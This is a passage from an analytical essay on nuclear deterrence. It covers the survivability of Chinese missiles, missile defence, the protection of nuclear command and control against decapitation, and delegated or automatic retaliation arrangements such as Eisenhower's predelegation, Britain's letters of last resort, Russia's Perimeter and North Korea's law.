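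The hunt for Scuds in Iraq is an imperfect guide to a search for mobile missiles in China. China is far larger and has much better air defences, which would make the search harder, but other differences would make it easier. Before that war the United States had not tried to map the Scuds' hiding places, as it has presumably done in China. The Chinese missile was about ten times as heavy as a Scud, and its launcher was the largest vehicle on Chinese roads and travelled with a convoy. American forces in Iraq also often spotted launchers without fixing their positions well enough for a conventional bomb, whereas a nuclear warhead needs much less precision to destroy a truck.

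Aircraft would struggle to patrol over China, so the search for mobile launchers would depend heavily on satellites. Radar satellites can follow moving vehicles at night and through cloud, but Glaser and Fetter estimate that covering China's deployment areas would cost $100 billion or more, and Congress had already rejected such a system as too expensive. Fleets of small camera satellites would be far cheaper but need daylight and clear skies. The United States can also listen for the launchers' radio signals, as it did with some success against Soviet mobile missiles.

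China could respond to these methods by hiding launchers in tunnels or mountain valleys, building decoys, sending very short radio messages or using land lines, and jamming or destroying the satellites. Glaser and Fetter concluded that China's mobile missiles would probably survive if it dispersed them early in a crisis and could fire them from places the United States had not identified in advance.

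Sensors have improved since then. In her 2021 essay *The Standstill Conundrum*, the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller pointed to commercial satellite networks that can revisit the same spot several times a day, some with sensors that work through darkness and cloud. AI tools can sort the images much faster than people. She expected Russia and China to lose the ability to hide their mobile missiles in the foreseeable future, and thought that all the major nuclear powers might lose their secure ability to retaliate in 20 or 25 years.

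This is a forecast, and imaging an area several times a day falls well short of continuous tracking. A launcher sighted three hours ago could have travelled 120 kilometres. To destroy a whole force, the attacker needs recent positions for nearly all the launchers at once and must distinguish them from decoys. But more frequent images would shrink the search areas, and a state with only a few dozen launchers has less room for mistakes.

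### How much retaliation a leader would risk

Even an attacker with good odds has to consider the missiles it might miss. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". He thought real political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder. On this view, it hardly matters whether two silos or eight survive, because either number would deter the attack.

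Glaser and Fetter accept this as an account of deterrence, but they separate it from damage limitation, which means reducing the harm that a nuclear war would do. For a leader at peace, the prospect of losing one city is more than enough reason not to attack. A leader who believes that the enemy is about to launch everything faces the choice between F and S described earlier, and might see a real difference between losing ten cities and losing fifty. The option of even a very imperfect disarming strike can therefore make a severe crisis more dangerous.

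They set two thresholds for meaningful damage limitation. The lower was ten medium-sized warheads on ten American cities, which could cause economic collapse well beyond the destroyed areas. The higher was 40 "equivalent megatons", a measure that adjusts for the energy large bombs waste on places already destroyed. That would kill about 20 per cent of Americans. In 2016 they thought that destroying China's silos would let the United States keep the damage below the higher threshold but not the lower one. They expected 100 mobile missiles to bring China close to the higher threshold as well.

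For decades, China had much less protection than this. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2020) modelled China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it "far from assured" in all three years. He inferred that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. In an earlier talk, Wu (2019) connected this to China's preference for political control of its nuclear weapons over their survival, and to its confidence in the taboo against using them.

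In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu argues that an attacker's doubt about complete success has to be fairly high before it deters nuclear threats. He cites the Soviet Union's threat of nuclear attack against China in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. He reports that the superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, after it had deployed the intermediate-range DF-3 missile, and that China's own leaders were not confident of it until the mid-1980s.

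It is hard to know how much the absence of an attack on China proves, because a government that never wanted a nuclear war with China would have held back whatever it believed about China's missiles. But Wu's work is evidence against treating a high kill probability as a prediction of attack. Lieber and Press's models show what an attacker could hope to destroy, not whether any leader would trust such a model enough to act on it.

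The disagreement about technology is narrower than it looks. In their brief, Lieber and Press accept that states can still deploy their weapons in ways that protect them, and mainly warn that weaker countries with small arsenals will find this difficult. Glaser and Fetter say that the outcome of the competition between America and China depends on how well China responds. China can afford to respond, but it is much less clear that North Korea can.

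### Missile defence against the survivors

A missile defence is most useful when there are few missiles left to stop. In 2016 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, in Alaska and California, intended for small attacks by countries such as North Korea. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, the figure Glaser and Fetter used. If 100 warheads arrive and each interceptor targets a different one, the defence stops about 13. If a first strike has left only four warheads, the defender can fire 11 interceptors at each and has a more than 90 per cent chance of stopping them all.

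Glaser and Fetter's own estimate falls between these cases. They assumed that 25 Chinese mobile missiles would survive an American strike and that 80 per cent of them would launch successfully, giving 20 warheads. If the United States fired two interceptors at each warhead, about ten would get through, the lower of their two damage thresholds.

That estimate assumes that China does nothing to defeat the interceptors. Outside the atmosphere a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defence has trouble telling them apart. China could also attack the radars that guide the interceptors, or set off a nuclear explosion in space that blinds radars and heat sensors over a wide area. Glaser and Fetter expected the vast majority of the warheads to get through if China used decoys and attacked the radars. Like the planners' mistake about silo strength, these measures can make many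 shots fail for the same reason. A decoy that works against one interceptor will probably work against the next, so firing 11 at each warhead may help much less than calculated.

In May 2025 President Trump announced a design for Golden Dome, a far more ambitious system that would defend the whole country and include interceptors in orbit. He said it would cost about $175 billion and be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. It is still under development. The orbiting interceptors would try to hit missiles during the few minutes when their engines are burning, before they can release warheads and decoys. But because they circle the Earth, only a small fraction of the interceptors would be near the launch site at any moment, and a large salvo could overwhelm them.

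The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses costs for Congress, estimated in the same month that enough orbiting interceptors to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. At anything like that price, Golden Dome would not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. But Russian and Chinese planners have to consider what it could do against the handful of missiles left after an American first strike. They also cannot be sure how well it will work, and it takes years to build more missiles, so they have reason to respond before the system exists.

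### Bombers on the ground

Destroying an aircraft takes much less force than destroying a silo. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks parked nearby. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, including long-range bombers. American officials told Reuters the drones hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

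Even by the lower figures, a country without nuclear weapons destroyed part of a nuclear power's bomber force with small drones. The aircraft stood in the open at bases that anyone could find on satellite images, and Russian air defences did not stop drones launched from so close by.

The attack is more limited evidence about a disarming strike. It left most of the bombers intact and did not involve Russia's silos, mobile missiles or submarines. Ukraine said it spent about 18 months preparing, and an attacker could not easily repeat this at every important base at once without being discovered. Russia also had not put the bombers on nuclear alert, which would have had crews ready to take off on warning. Russia does not depend on its bombers for retaliation, so the losses did little to change the nuclear balance. In *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a reply to Lieber and Press, the Russian-forces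 specialist Pavel Podvig noted that Russian planners had never assumed their bombers would survive an attack.

### Building more targets

A state that fears its missiles could be destroyed can build more of them, or more places to put them. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that improving American capabilities might put strong pressure on China to enlarge its force so that enough would survive. In 2021, outside analysts studying satellite images found that China, which previously had about 20 silos, was building more than 300 in three large fields in its northern deserts.

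Having many silos helps China even against accurate missiles. If the attacker aims two warheads at each silo, with the same performance as in the first example, it needs 640 warheads to attack 320 silos. That is more than a third of all the warheads that the United States has deployed. About eight silos survive on average, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 2,500. China does not have to fill every silo. If the attacker cannot tell which ones are empty, it has to use two warheads on each of those as well, though China has spent nothing on missiles for them.

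The United States spreads 400 missiles among 450 silos. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* accepts that the missiles would be difficult to eliminate in a first strike because an attacker would need so many weapons. Even a successful attacker would have far fewer warheads left for anything else.

China's nuclear arsenal is now much larger than the one Glaser and Fetter studied. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected it to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The stockpile had reached about 620 warheads by January 2026, most of them apparently still in storage. This growth makes an American disarming strike much harder. It is also consistent with Wu's 2019 judgement that the United States was very unlikely to push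 China's deterrent back below its 2010 level.

It also gives American planners more to worry about. A missile in a silo can be used to retaliate only if it survives the attack or is launched before the attack arrives, so large silo fields give China a reason to consider launching on warning. The same missiles could also be used in a first strike, and the United States cannot tell from satellite images which use China intends. One obvious American response is to put stored warheads back on existing missiles, which the end of New START now permits. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, found a similar pattern in the Cold War. The technical basis for a lasting stalemate existed by the mid-1960s, but neither superpower ever concluded that the stalemate would last, and each kept looking for a way to escape it.

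## How command and control is protected against decapitation

The command system that receives warning of an attack and orders a launch has far fewer critical sites than a large missile force has silos, and many of those sites are in known locations. Since the late 1950s, governments have tried to protect the system by burying some command posts, putting others in aircraft, and duplicating the links between them.

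### From the first warning to the launch

The American system is the best documented. Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and ground radars then track the missiles as they approach. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the polar routes from Russia, and others on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts watch for missiles from submarines. Hays explains that the rules require confirmation from two kinds of sensor that use different physics, such as infrared and radar. This guards against false alarms, but an attacker who blinded one kind could leave the president with an unconfirmed warning. The radars are at fixed sites, and Russia and China have both tested missiles that can hit satellites. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026) cites reports that Russia might explode a nuclear weapon in space to disable American satellites. But losing many sensors at once would strongly suggest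 that an attack had begun.

Officers at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado assess the warning and pass their judgement to the president and senior commanders, who confer over secure lines. The main hub for these calls is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, with a backup inside Raven Rock Mountain in Pennsylvania. An attack could destroy the hub, but the conference can also fail without one. In a 1977 exercise, Defense Secretary Harold Brown could not get all the regional commanders and service chiefs onto a secure call, and several commanders did not reach their secure phones in time. President Jimmy Carter took part in a later exercise and found the binder of nuclear options too complex to understand.

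Only the US president can order a nuclear strike, so an attacker may try to kill the president or cut off his communications. If he dies, his authority passes to the vice president, then to the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet. Most of them work in Washington, and a successor who survives cannot order a strike until someone finds them and connects them to the nuclear forces. When Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, tested the evacuation plan in February 1977, the president's helicopter arrived late and the organisers could not locate most of the other officials.

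The president then proves his identity with a code, and a command centre converts his decision into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted order to the forces. The message goes out by several routes, including satellites, radio and low-frequency transmissions to submarines. An attacker can jam these routes, bomb the transmitters or damage electronics over a wide area with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The main protections are shielding equipment and having more routes than the attacker can cut.

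At the end of the chain, crews check that the launch order is genuine and fire. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) describes a night during the Cold War when the Pentagon ordered him and a crewmate, on duty in an underground launch centre in Montana, to prepare to launch. They took the keys and authentication codes out of a safe, strapped themselves into their chairs to withstand the blast of incoming Soviet warheads, and waited for a launch order that never came. If an attack destroys such launch centres, the crew of a Navy E-6B aircraft can fire the missiles by radio.

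### Always and never

The always/never rule is hard to satisfy because many measures that help retaliation also make a wrongful launch easier. Suppose a state has one command post that can order a launch, and the post has a 20 per cent chance of surviving an attack. If the state has ten such posts instead, and each can act alone, the chance that at least one survives rises to 89 per cent. But if each post also has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ordering a launch by mistake or without permission, the chance of a wrongful launch over 50 years is about 5 per cent with one post and 39 per cent with ten.

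Requiring any two of the ten posts to agree cuts the 50-year risk of a wrongful launch to about 0.2 per cent, while the chance that enough posts survive falls only to 62 per cent. These figures are invented, and they assume that the posts fail independently. In practice, the same false alarm could mislead two posts. Hays notes that many important American sites are clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, so the same attack could also disable several posts.

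Locks on the weapons involve a similar trade-off. A permissive action link prevents a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code. Holding the code centrally stops a rogue officer from using the weapon, but it also stops a loyal one if the centre is destroyed before sending the code.

Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, classifies command systems by when leaders give crews the ability to fire. Under delegative control, crews have usable weapons even in peacetime. Under conditional control, leaders restrict the weapons in normal times and lift the restrictions early in a crisis. Under assertive control, leaders keep the restrictions in place until late in a crisis, often by storing warheads and missiles separately. Arceneaux considers assertive control the least likely to start an unintended war and the most exposed to a first strike.

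His classification concerns whether crews are physically able to use the weapons. Permission to use them without a fresh order, called predelegation, is a separate matter.

### How few warheads might be enough

In the early 1980s several analysts argued that the superpowers had protected their weapons much better than the means of commanding them. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, estimated in 1981 that 50 to 100 warheads would probably be enough to destroy the fixed sites of the American national command system or badly disrupt its links to the forces. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, Steinbruner (1986) put the requirement at 1 to 5 per cent of either superpower's arsenal, and thought 1 per cent was likely to be enough. Each side had very roughly 10,000 long-range warheads at the time, so 1 per cent of those would be about 100, near the top of Ball's range.

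Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that the command system was too weak for effective retaliation and that this weakness invited the Soviet Union to strike first. He thought that after a surprise attack the system might be unable to reach either the decision-makers or the units that had to carry out their orders.

These estimates concern the ability to run an organised nuclear war, which is harder than retaliating at all. Steinbruner expected fairly substantial numbers of weapons to survive an attack, but not the organisation needed to manage them. A submarine captain who received a partial or outdated order might miss every military target in the plan and still destroy several cities. The attacker would also have to hit around 100 sites almost simultaneously, because the first explosions would alert the rest. So the studies make a strong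 case that the United States could not have fought the long, controlled war its planners wanted, but a weaker one that a Soviet leader could have counted on escaping retaliation.

A Defense Nuclear Agency study in the 1970s found that a massive Soviet attack would destroy most fixed command centres and hinder the airborne ones. By the end of 1980 President Jimmy Carter had signed directives on emergency telecommunications and on keeping the government running after an attack. On 1 March 1982 President Ronald Reagan watched an exercise in which red dots marking Soviet strikes spread across a map of the United States. That September he approved a plan to send several teams to secret locations in a crisis. Each team would have a cabinet secretary who might become president and a group of supporting officials, often including a retired senior figure.

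The defence budgets for 1985 to 1989 paid for more mobile command equipment, better shielding and more alternative communication routes. Improvements in this period included Milstar, a satellite network designed to keep working through jamming and nuclear effects. These improvements should have raised the number of warheads an attacker needed, but none of the three authors' figures can simply be updated, because the most important details are secret. Russia's force has since shrunk to about 1,800 deployed warheads, which favours the defender because an attack with 100 warheads would now use nearly 6 per cent of that force instead of 1 per cent.

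### Bunkers, aircraft and successors

A bunker protects the people inside it, but the enemy usually knows where it is. Edelman expects an attacker to destroy America's fixed backup sites in any decapitation attempt. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara wanted a much deeper shelter for senior leaders in the 1960s, but President Lyndon Johnson cancelled it. A former official recalled that Johnson called it "the stupidest idea he had ever heard" and refused to hide in an expensive hole while Washington burned.

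Russia and China have invested in deep underground command posts. Great depth may force an attacker to use several large warheads on one site, but a bunker does not protect the deterrent if its leaders survive without a working antenna or cable to send orders out.

The United States relied more on aircraft. From 3 February 1961 until July 1990, under a programme called Looking Glass, the Air Force always had a command aircraft in the air, ready to take over the bombers and missiles if the headquarters in Nebraska was destroyed. Earlier trials had tested whether such an aircraft could take off within 15 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive sooner, so an aircraft already flying is much safer than one waiting on a runway. The larger E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 meant for the president and defence secretary, now waits on the ground and can leave within minutes. The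 Air Force varies its location so that an attacker cannot be sure which airfield to hit. There are few of these planes, and they eventually need fuel and a runway.

According to Arceneaux, Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff must act together to authorise a launch. This guards against one reckless leader, but it protects retaliation only if the survivors can act when one of the three is dead. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack, there is a 12.5 per cent chance that all three survive and an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one does. Russia also has a system called Perimeter, meant to send a launch order if the leadership is destroyed.

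Arceneaux classifies Russia's system as conditional, partly because he says Russia keeps its warheads off its ballistic missiles in peacetime. That description fits Russia's many shorter-range weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with the many Russian missile warheads that Kristensen and Korda count as on high alert. Their account is more convincing for the long-range missiles.

China's assertive control protects the leadership's monopoly on the decision to launch, but it makes a launch order harder to carry out after an attack. If most warheads are in storage, the order has to reach the storage sites and transport units as well as the launch crews, over damaged roads and communications. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) reported in *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* that China was adding modern technology to a fairly simple command system, while the United States was trying to renew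 a vast array of systems that were decades old. A simple system is easier to replace, but an attacker may need to cut fewer routes to disable it. As China puts more missiles on alert, its leaders will need faster links to the crews and may find it harder to keep such tight control.

Pakistan has the least time to react, because Indian missiles could reach its capital within minutes, and the country is too narrow for its leaders to retreat far. The National Command Authority, a committee chaired by the prime minister, formally controls the weapons, and the Strategic Plans Division, a military organisation, manages them day to day. Pakistan's best protection is probably to spread warheads and launchers over many sites, so that no single attack can destroy them all. But it keeps the warheads in storage, and would have to bring them out and assemble them early in a crisis to use this protection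 fully. More local officers would then be handling complete weapons just as communications became unreliable.

### Replacing the American system

Several of the American aircraft and satellites are near the end of their working lives. The E-4B entered service in the 1970s. In 2024 the Air Force awarded a contract worth about $13 billion for its replacement, the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, which will use newer Boeing 747-8 airliners. As of Edelman's 2026 study, there was no date for the first aircraft to become operational.

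The Navy's E-6B, which entered service in 1989, relays orders to submarines and also carries out the old Looking Glass mission. The Navy is extending its life to 2038 and plans to replace it in the submarine role with an aircraft based on the C-130J, a propeller-driven transport. Small fleets like these have little spare capacity. In 2019 two E-6Bs had serious accidents within months of each other, one when it hit a bird.

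Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared will replace the current missile-warning satellites. The Space Force intends it as a step towards a larger number of satellites, which would be harder to disable. The communications satellites that succeeded Milstar have been in orbit for up to about 15 years, and their replacement, Evolved Strategic Satcom, is due to begin operating by 2032. New satellites are little use without ground stations that can handle their data, so Hays stresses a Pentagon official's advice to deliver the ground equipment before the satellites or at the same time.

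The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of modernising NC3 at $154 billion over ten years. Edelman's history suggests that a lack of money may be less of a problem than a lack of attention. The armed services have to fund command systems from the same budgets as their aircraft, ships and missiles, which they usually prefer, and presidents have tended to take an interest only after a scare. His study argues for more spending on NC3, so it stresses the danger. But the late helicopter and the unanswered phones support his account, because officials found these failures only when somebody senior asked for a test.

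### When protection calms a crisis and when it alarms a rival

A leader who trusts the command system can wait for an ambiguous warning to be resolved before deciding whether to launch, and he has less reason to hand authority to subordinates. His rival also has less to gain from striking first. In the earlier example, a command system that could defeat the decapitation weapon would raise the rival's threshold for a first strike from 45 per cent back to 90 per cent. For this reason, Hermann reports, experts generally accepted that both superpowers would be safer if each believed its own command system could survive an attack.

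Protection that a state switches on during a crisis is more dangerous than protection that is always in place. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is about to attack, and then sees the rival's leaders leaving the capital. If a state planning an attack would evacuate its leaders perhaps 90 per cent of the time, and a frightened state only 10 per cent of the time, the government should raise its estimate of an attack to 50 per cent. That is above the 45 per cent threshold for striking first, so the government now has a reason to strike. If frightened states evacuate half the time, the estimate rises only to about 17 per cent.

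A completed evacuation also makes decapitation harder, which pushes the rival's threshold for attack back up. The most dangerous period is therefore probably while the leaders are in transit, when the rival has seen them leave and may think it has an hour left in which a decapitation strike could still work.

States can reduce this danger by making protection permanent. If a qualified successor is always away from the capital and a command aircraft is always ready, a state has less to change when a crisis begins. Edelman wants senior officials to rehearse continuity plans regularly and the government to announce that they have done so, to convince Russia and China that decapitation would fail. This seems sensible in calm times, but during a confrontation an adversary could mistake a rehearsal for the actual execution of those plans.

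Leaders also have less control over these signals than they may think. During the 1973 war in the Middle East, American officials put forces on alert to send Moscow a diplomatic message, and they expected to keep the alert secret from the public. Steinbruner comments that American forces could not be put on alert without the public finding out, and that the officials' mistake showed how little they knew about what they were ordering. He expected armed forces in a severe crisis to shift from preventing unauthorised use towards making sure that orders got through, with much of this happening through local decisions that nobody at the centre could fully direct.

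### Whether to threaten the enemy's leaders

The United States planned to attack Soviet leaders while trying to protect its own. Presidential Directive 59, which Carter signed in July 1980, called for the ability to direct most of an initial response at military and control targets. Its supporters believed that Soviet leaders were preparing to survive and win a nuclear war. If those leaders valued their own power more than their citizens, a threat to their bunkers and system of rule might deter them even if a threat to cities did not. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Spurgeon Keeny, the deputy director of the government's arms control agency, thought this was excessive and that the ability to destroy a smaller number of urban and industrial centres was enough.

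The physicist Ashton Carter (1985), later defence secretary, pointed to a contradiction in American plans. The Pentagon said it must be able to end a major nuclear war on favourable terms, which would require command systems to keep working for weeks or months. But American military leaders had also suggested attacking the Soviet leadership, and Carter asked who would then be available to cooperate in ending the war. A ceasefire needs someone on the other side who can agree to it and whose forces will obey. Killing that person might leave hundreds of separate commanders with nuclear weapons and no order to stop.

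The United States could plan to hold back attacks on enemy leaders until the end of a war, which would be better than killing them in the first hour because they would have something to lose by continuing. But the enemy cannot see this plan, only accurate weapons aimed at its command posts that would be just as useful for a surprise attack. Steinbruner argued that a threat to a state's ability to control its forces gives it a powerful incentive to start the war if it decides that it can no longer avoid the threat. The threatened state might also loosen control over its weapons, which would make a ceasefire even harder.

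The case for threatening to kill an enemy's leader is strongest against a dictator who would sacrifice his population but not himself. American policy towards North Korea rests on this idea. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review says that Kim Jong Un's regime could not use nuclear weapons and survive. Slower and more certain retaliation, by forces that can survive a first strike, would deter such a dictator about as well as the ability to kill him within minutes, and would give him less reason to fire early. Against Russia or China, whose leaders would already lose most of what they govern in a nuclear war, a fast decapitation option probably adds little to deterrence and makes a crisis more dangerous.

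## Delegated and automatic retaliation

Killing a country's leaders prevents retaliation only if nobody else can order it. A state can therefore arrange for other people, or a machine, to retaliate if its leaders are dead or cannot be reached. In the earlier example, a decapitation strike with a 50 per cent chance of preventing retaliation cut the attacker's expected loss from 90 to 45. If the victim has an arrangement that would work in four out of five cases where the strike silences its leaders, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation falls to 10 per cent. This raises the attacker's expected loss to 81 and its threshold for striking first from 45 to 81 per cent.

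The arrangement deters only an attacker that knows about it or at least suspects it. Any other attacker still expects to lose 45, so it is not deterred, and the retaliation comes as a surprise. The arrangement can also lead to a launch when nobody has attacked. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and North Korea have handled these problems very differently.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

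In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower began to predelegate the use of nuclear weapons, at first only for the air defence of American territory. He signed a broader authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. Burr (2001) published most of the text in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The instructions covered the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others.

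McGeorge Bundy summarised the rules for President Lyndon Johnson in a 1964 memorandum, which the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, got declassified. They distinguished three situations:

- Against bombers heading for the United States, or submarines about to fire at it, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas without consulting the president.
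- If Soviet forces attacked American forces overseas, the commander had to make every effort to reach the president that was "consistent with the preservation of his command". If he failed, or had to act at once to avoid a catastrophic defeat, he could use nuclear weapons on the attacking forces. He could not strike Soviet territory unless the United States was under attack too.
- If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack the Soviet Union.

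The last rule addressed decapitation and set a fairly high standard of evidence. The declassified parts of the general's orders, which the Office of the Historian published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, required him to confirm, by procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred". He also had to be unable to contact the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor.

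The rule for forces overseas was looser. Burr notes that, apart from a mention of missiles, the instructions did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, an American general could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it, since NATO already planned to use nuclear weapons early in a major European war. He worried more about the authority spreading to lower ranks. He told officials that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want senior commanders to pass the power on without his approval. Air defence added to the danger, because American plans for stopping a bomber attack involved thousands of nuclear weapons (National Security Archive, 2010).

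Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that a leak would lead allies to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. During the 1964 election campaign Johnson publicly denied that commanders had any such authority, and he did not correct this when Bundy advised him to make a statement. The first published reference to the instructions appeared only in the early 1980s. A Soviet planner might well have guessed that they existed, but Johnson's denial gave him a reason to think otherwise. The secrecy therefore removed much of the instructions' value in deterring decapitation, though they still made retaliation more likely.

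It is unclear how much of this survives. In 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### Britain's letters of last resort

Each British prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one to the commander of each of the country's SSBNs. Each letter stays in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News in *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. The commander opens it if he has lost contact with his superiors and concludes that the British state no longer exists.

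Naval Gazing (2026), a naval history site, lists four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, serve under a surviving friendly government such as the American or Australian one, or use your own judgement. This list is widely repeated but unofficial. The journalist Tom Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence what the options were, and it replied that it held no information on them (*Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). James Callaghan is the only former prime minister to have said which option he favoured. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, he reluctantly supported retaliation.

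The prime minister has therefore made the decision before dying, unless the letter leaves it to the commander, and the crew gathers the evidence that Britain has been attacked. The full list of checks is secret. The best-known check is whether the submarine can still pick up the BBC's *Today* programme, a detail that the encyclopaedia entry *Letters of last resort* takes from the historian Peter Hennessy. A few days of silence count as the ultimate test. Broadcasts can stop for other reasons, and a submerged crew has few ways to investigate, but it can wait for days, which makes a launch on a brief false alarm very unlikely.

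The letter can also be out of date. Nobody can replace it while the submarine is on patrol, and Tony Blair was annoyed in 1997 to find that one boat had left with a letter written by his predecessor, John Major.

Britain acknowledges that its letters of last resort exist but keeps their contents secret, and this is enough for deterrence. An attacker who sees a one-in-three chance that the letter orders restraint still expects a two-in-three chance of retaliation from a submarine with about 40 warheads. A prime minister who would never retaliate can therefore order restraint in the letter and still keep most of the deterrent effect.

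### What is known about Perimeter

In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, as only partly automatic, despite its reputation as a machine that would fire Russia's missiles by itself. Somebody first has to activate it. It then monitors radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detects one, it checks whether a communications link to the leadership still works. If the link has failed, the system treats the leaders as dead and transfers launch authority to a relatively junior official in a protected bunker. Other accounts add rockets that, in flight, would broadcast the launch order to surviving missiles.

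On this account, a human crew still has to decide to fire. The account is reasonably well established, but outsiders rely more on interviews and journalism than on Soviet documents. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite a 2009 magazine article for it. They think the system may still operate in some form. Claims about its present sensors or a fully automatic mode are closer to rumour.

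Requiring both an explosion and a dead link protects against many false alarms, because a faulty seismic sensor should not also cut the line to Moscow. But a single accidental or terrorist explosion near the capital could trip the sensors and break the link at the same time. The officer in the bunker would then have the authority to launch while knowing little beyond the system's readings. Perimeter could also fail to retaliate after a real attack, if the officer refused to fire or the attack destroyed his bunker.

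Perimeter might have made the Soviet Union safer in a crisis because, like any command system that can survive an attack, it gave leaders less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. But the Soviet government never announced it during the Cold War, and it could not deter the United States while it was secret.

### North Korea's law and its new constitution

North Korea has made its arrangement public. A law of 8 September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons, but if an attack by hostile forces places the command system "in danger", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Arms Control Association reports in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

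"Automatically" here could mean standing orders to officers, with no computer involved. The law does not make clear who would judge that the command system was in danger, or on what evidence. It covers non-nuclear attacks and does not require Kim to be dead. A conventional missile strike on a communications site might qualify, and so might a breakdown that a frightened officer mistook for sabotage. Analysts told Reuters that delegation to lower commanders in a crisis could raise the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation (*New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use*, carried by Lincoln Daily News).

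In May 2026 the South Korean government released the text of a revised North Korean constitution. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization". The article only permits delegation, but some news reports, including one from Fox News, described the revision as ordering automatic retaliation if Kim is killed. The words Fox quoted match the 2022 law.

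38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges that the article probably discloses existing war plans in broad terms rather than changing them. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats the article as the first explicit mention of delegation. The report links the change to South Korea's plans to strike the North's leaders and to the spread of North Korean weapons to mobile launchers, whose crews could lose contact with the capital.

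The institute doubts whether Kim would delegate in practice. A ruler who has concentrated all power in himself has good reason not to let a general fire nuclear weapons without him. If he waits to delegate until he is under attack, the order may come too late. But his enemies cannot count on that, and much of the deterrent effect comes from their uncertainty.

### How much risk the protection is worth

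All these arrangements work by weakening the "never" half of the always/never rule, and a state can easily weaken it too much. Suppose a state faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a decapitation attack. An arrangement that deters every such attack but has a 1 in 500 chance each year of launching by mistake would double the state's yearly risk of nuclear war.

The state could switch the arrangement on only in crises. If crises took up two weeks a year and mistakes were spread evenly over time, the risk of a mistaken launch would fall to 1 in 13,000. The true risk would be higher, because mistakes are more likely in a crisis, when crews are nervous and rivals are moving their forces. But nearly all the danger of a decapitation attack also falls in those weeks, so switching the arrangement on only then seems clearly better than leaving it on all year.

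The British commander can spend days making sure of what has happened, while a North Korean officer following the words "automatically and immediately" would have almost no time to check. Leaders with a small land-based force may feel they have no choice but to retaliate quickly, because their weapons might not survive for days.

### Automated threats and British politicians

Automatic systems could also make an aggressive threat believable. Schelling compared some crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window is likely to win, provided the other driver sees him do it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, since a computer will carry out a ruinous threat unless somebody has programmed it not to.

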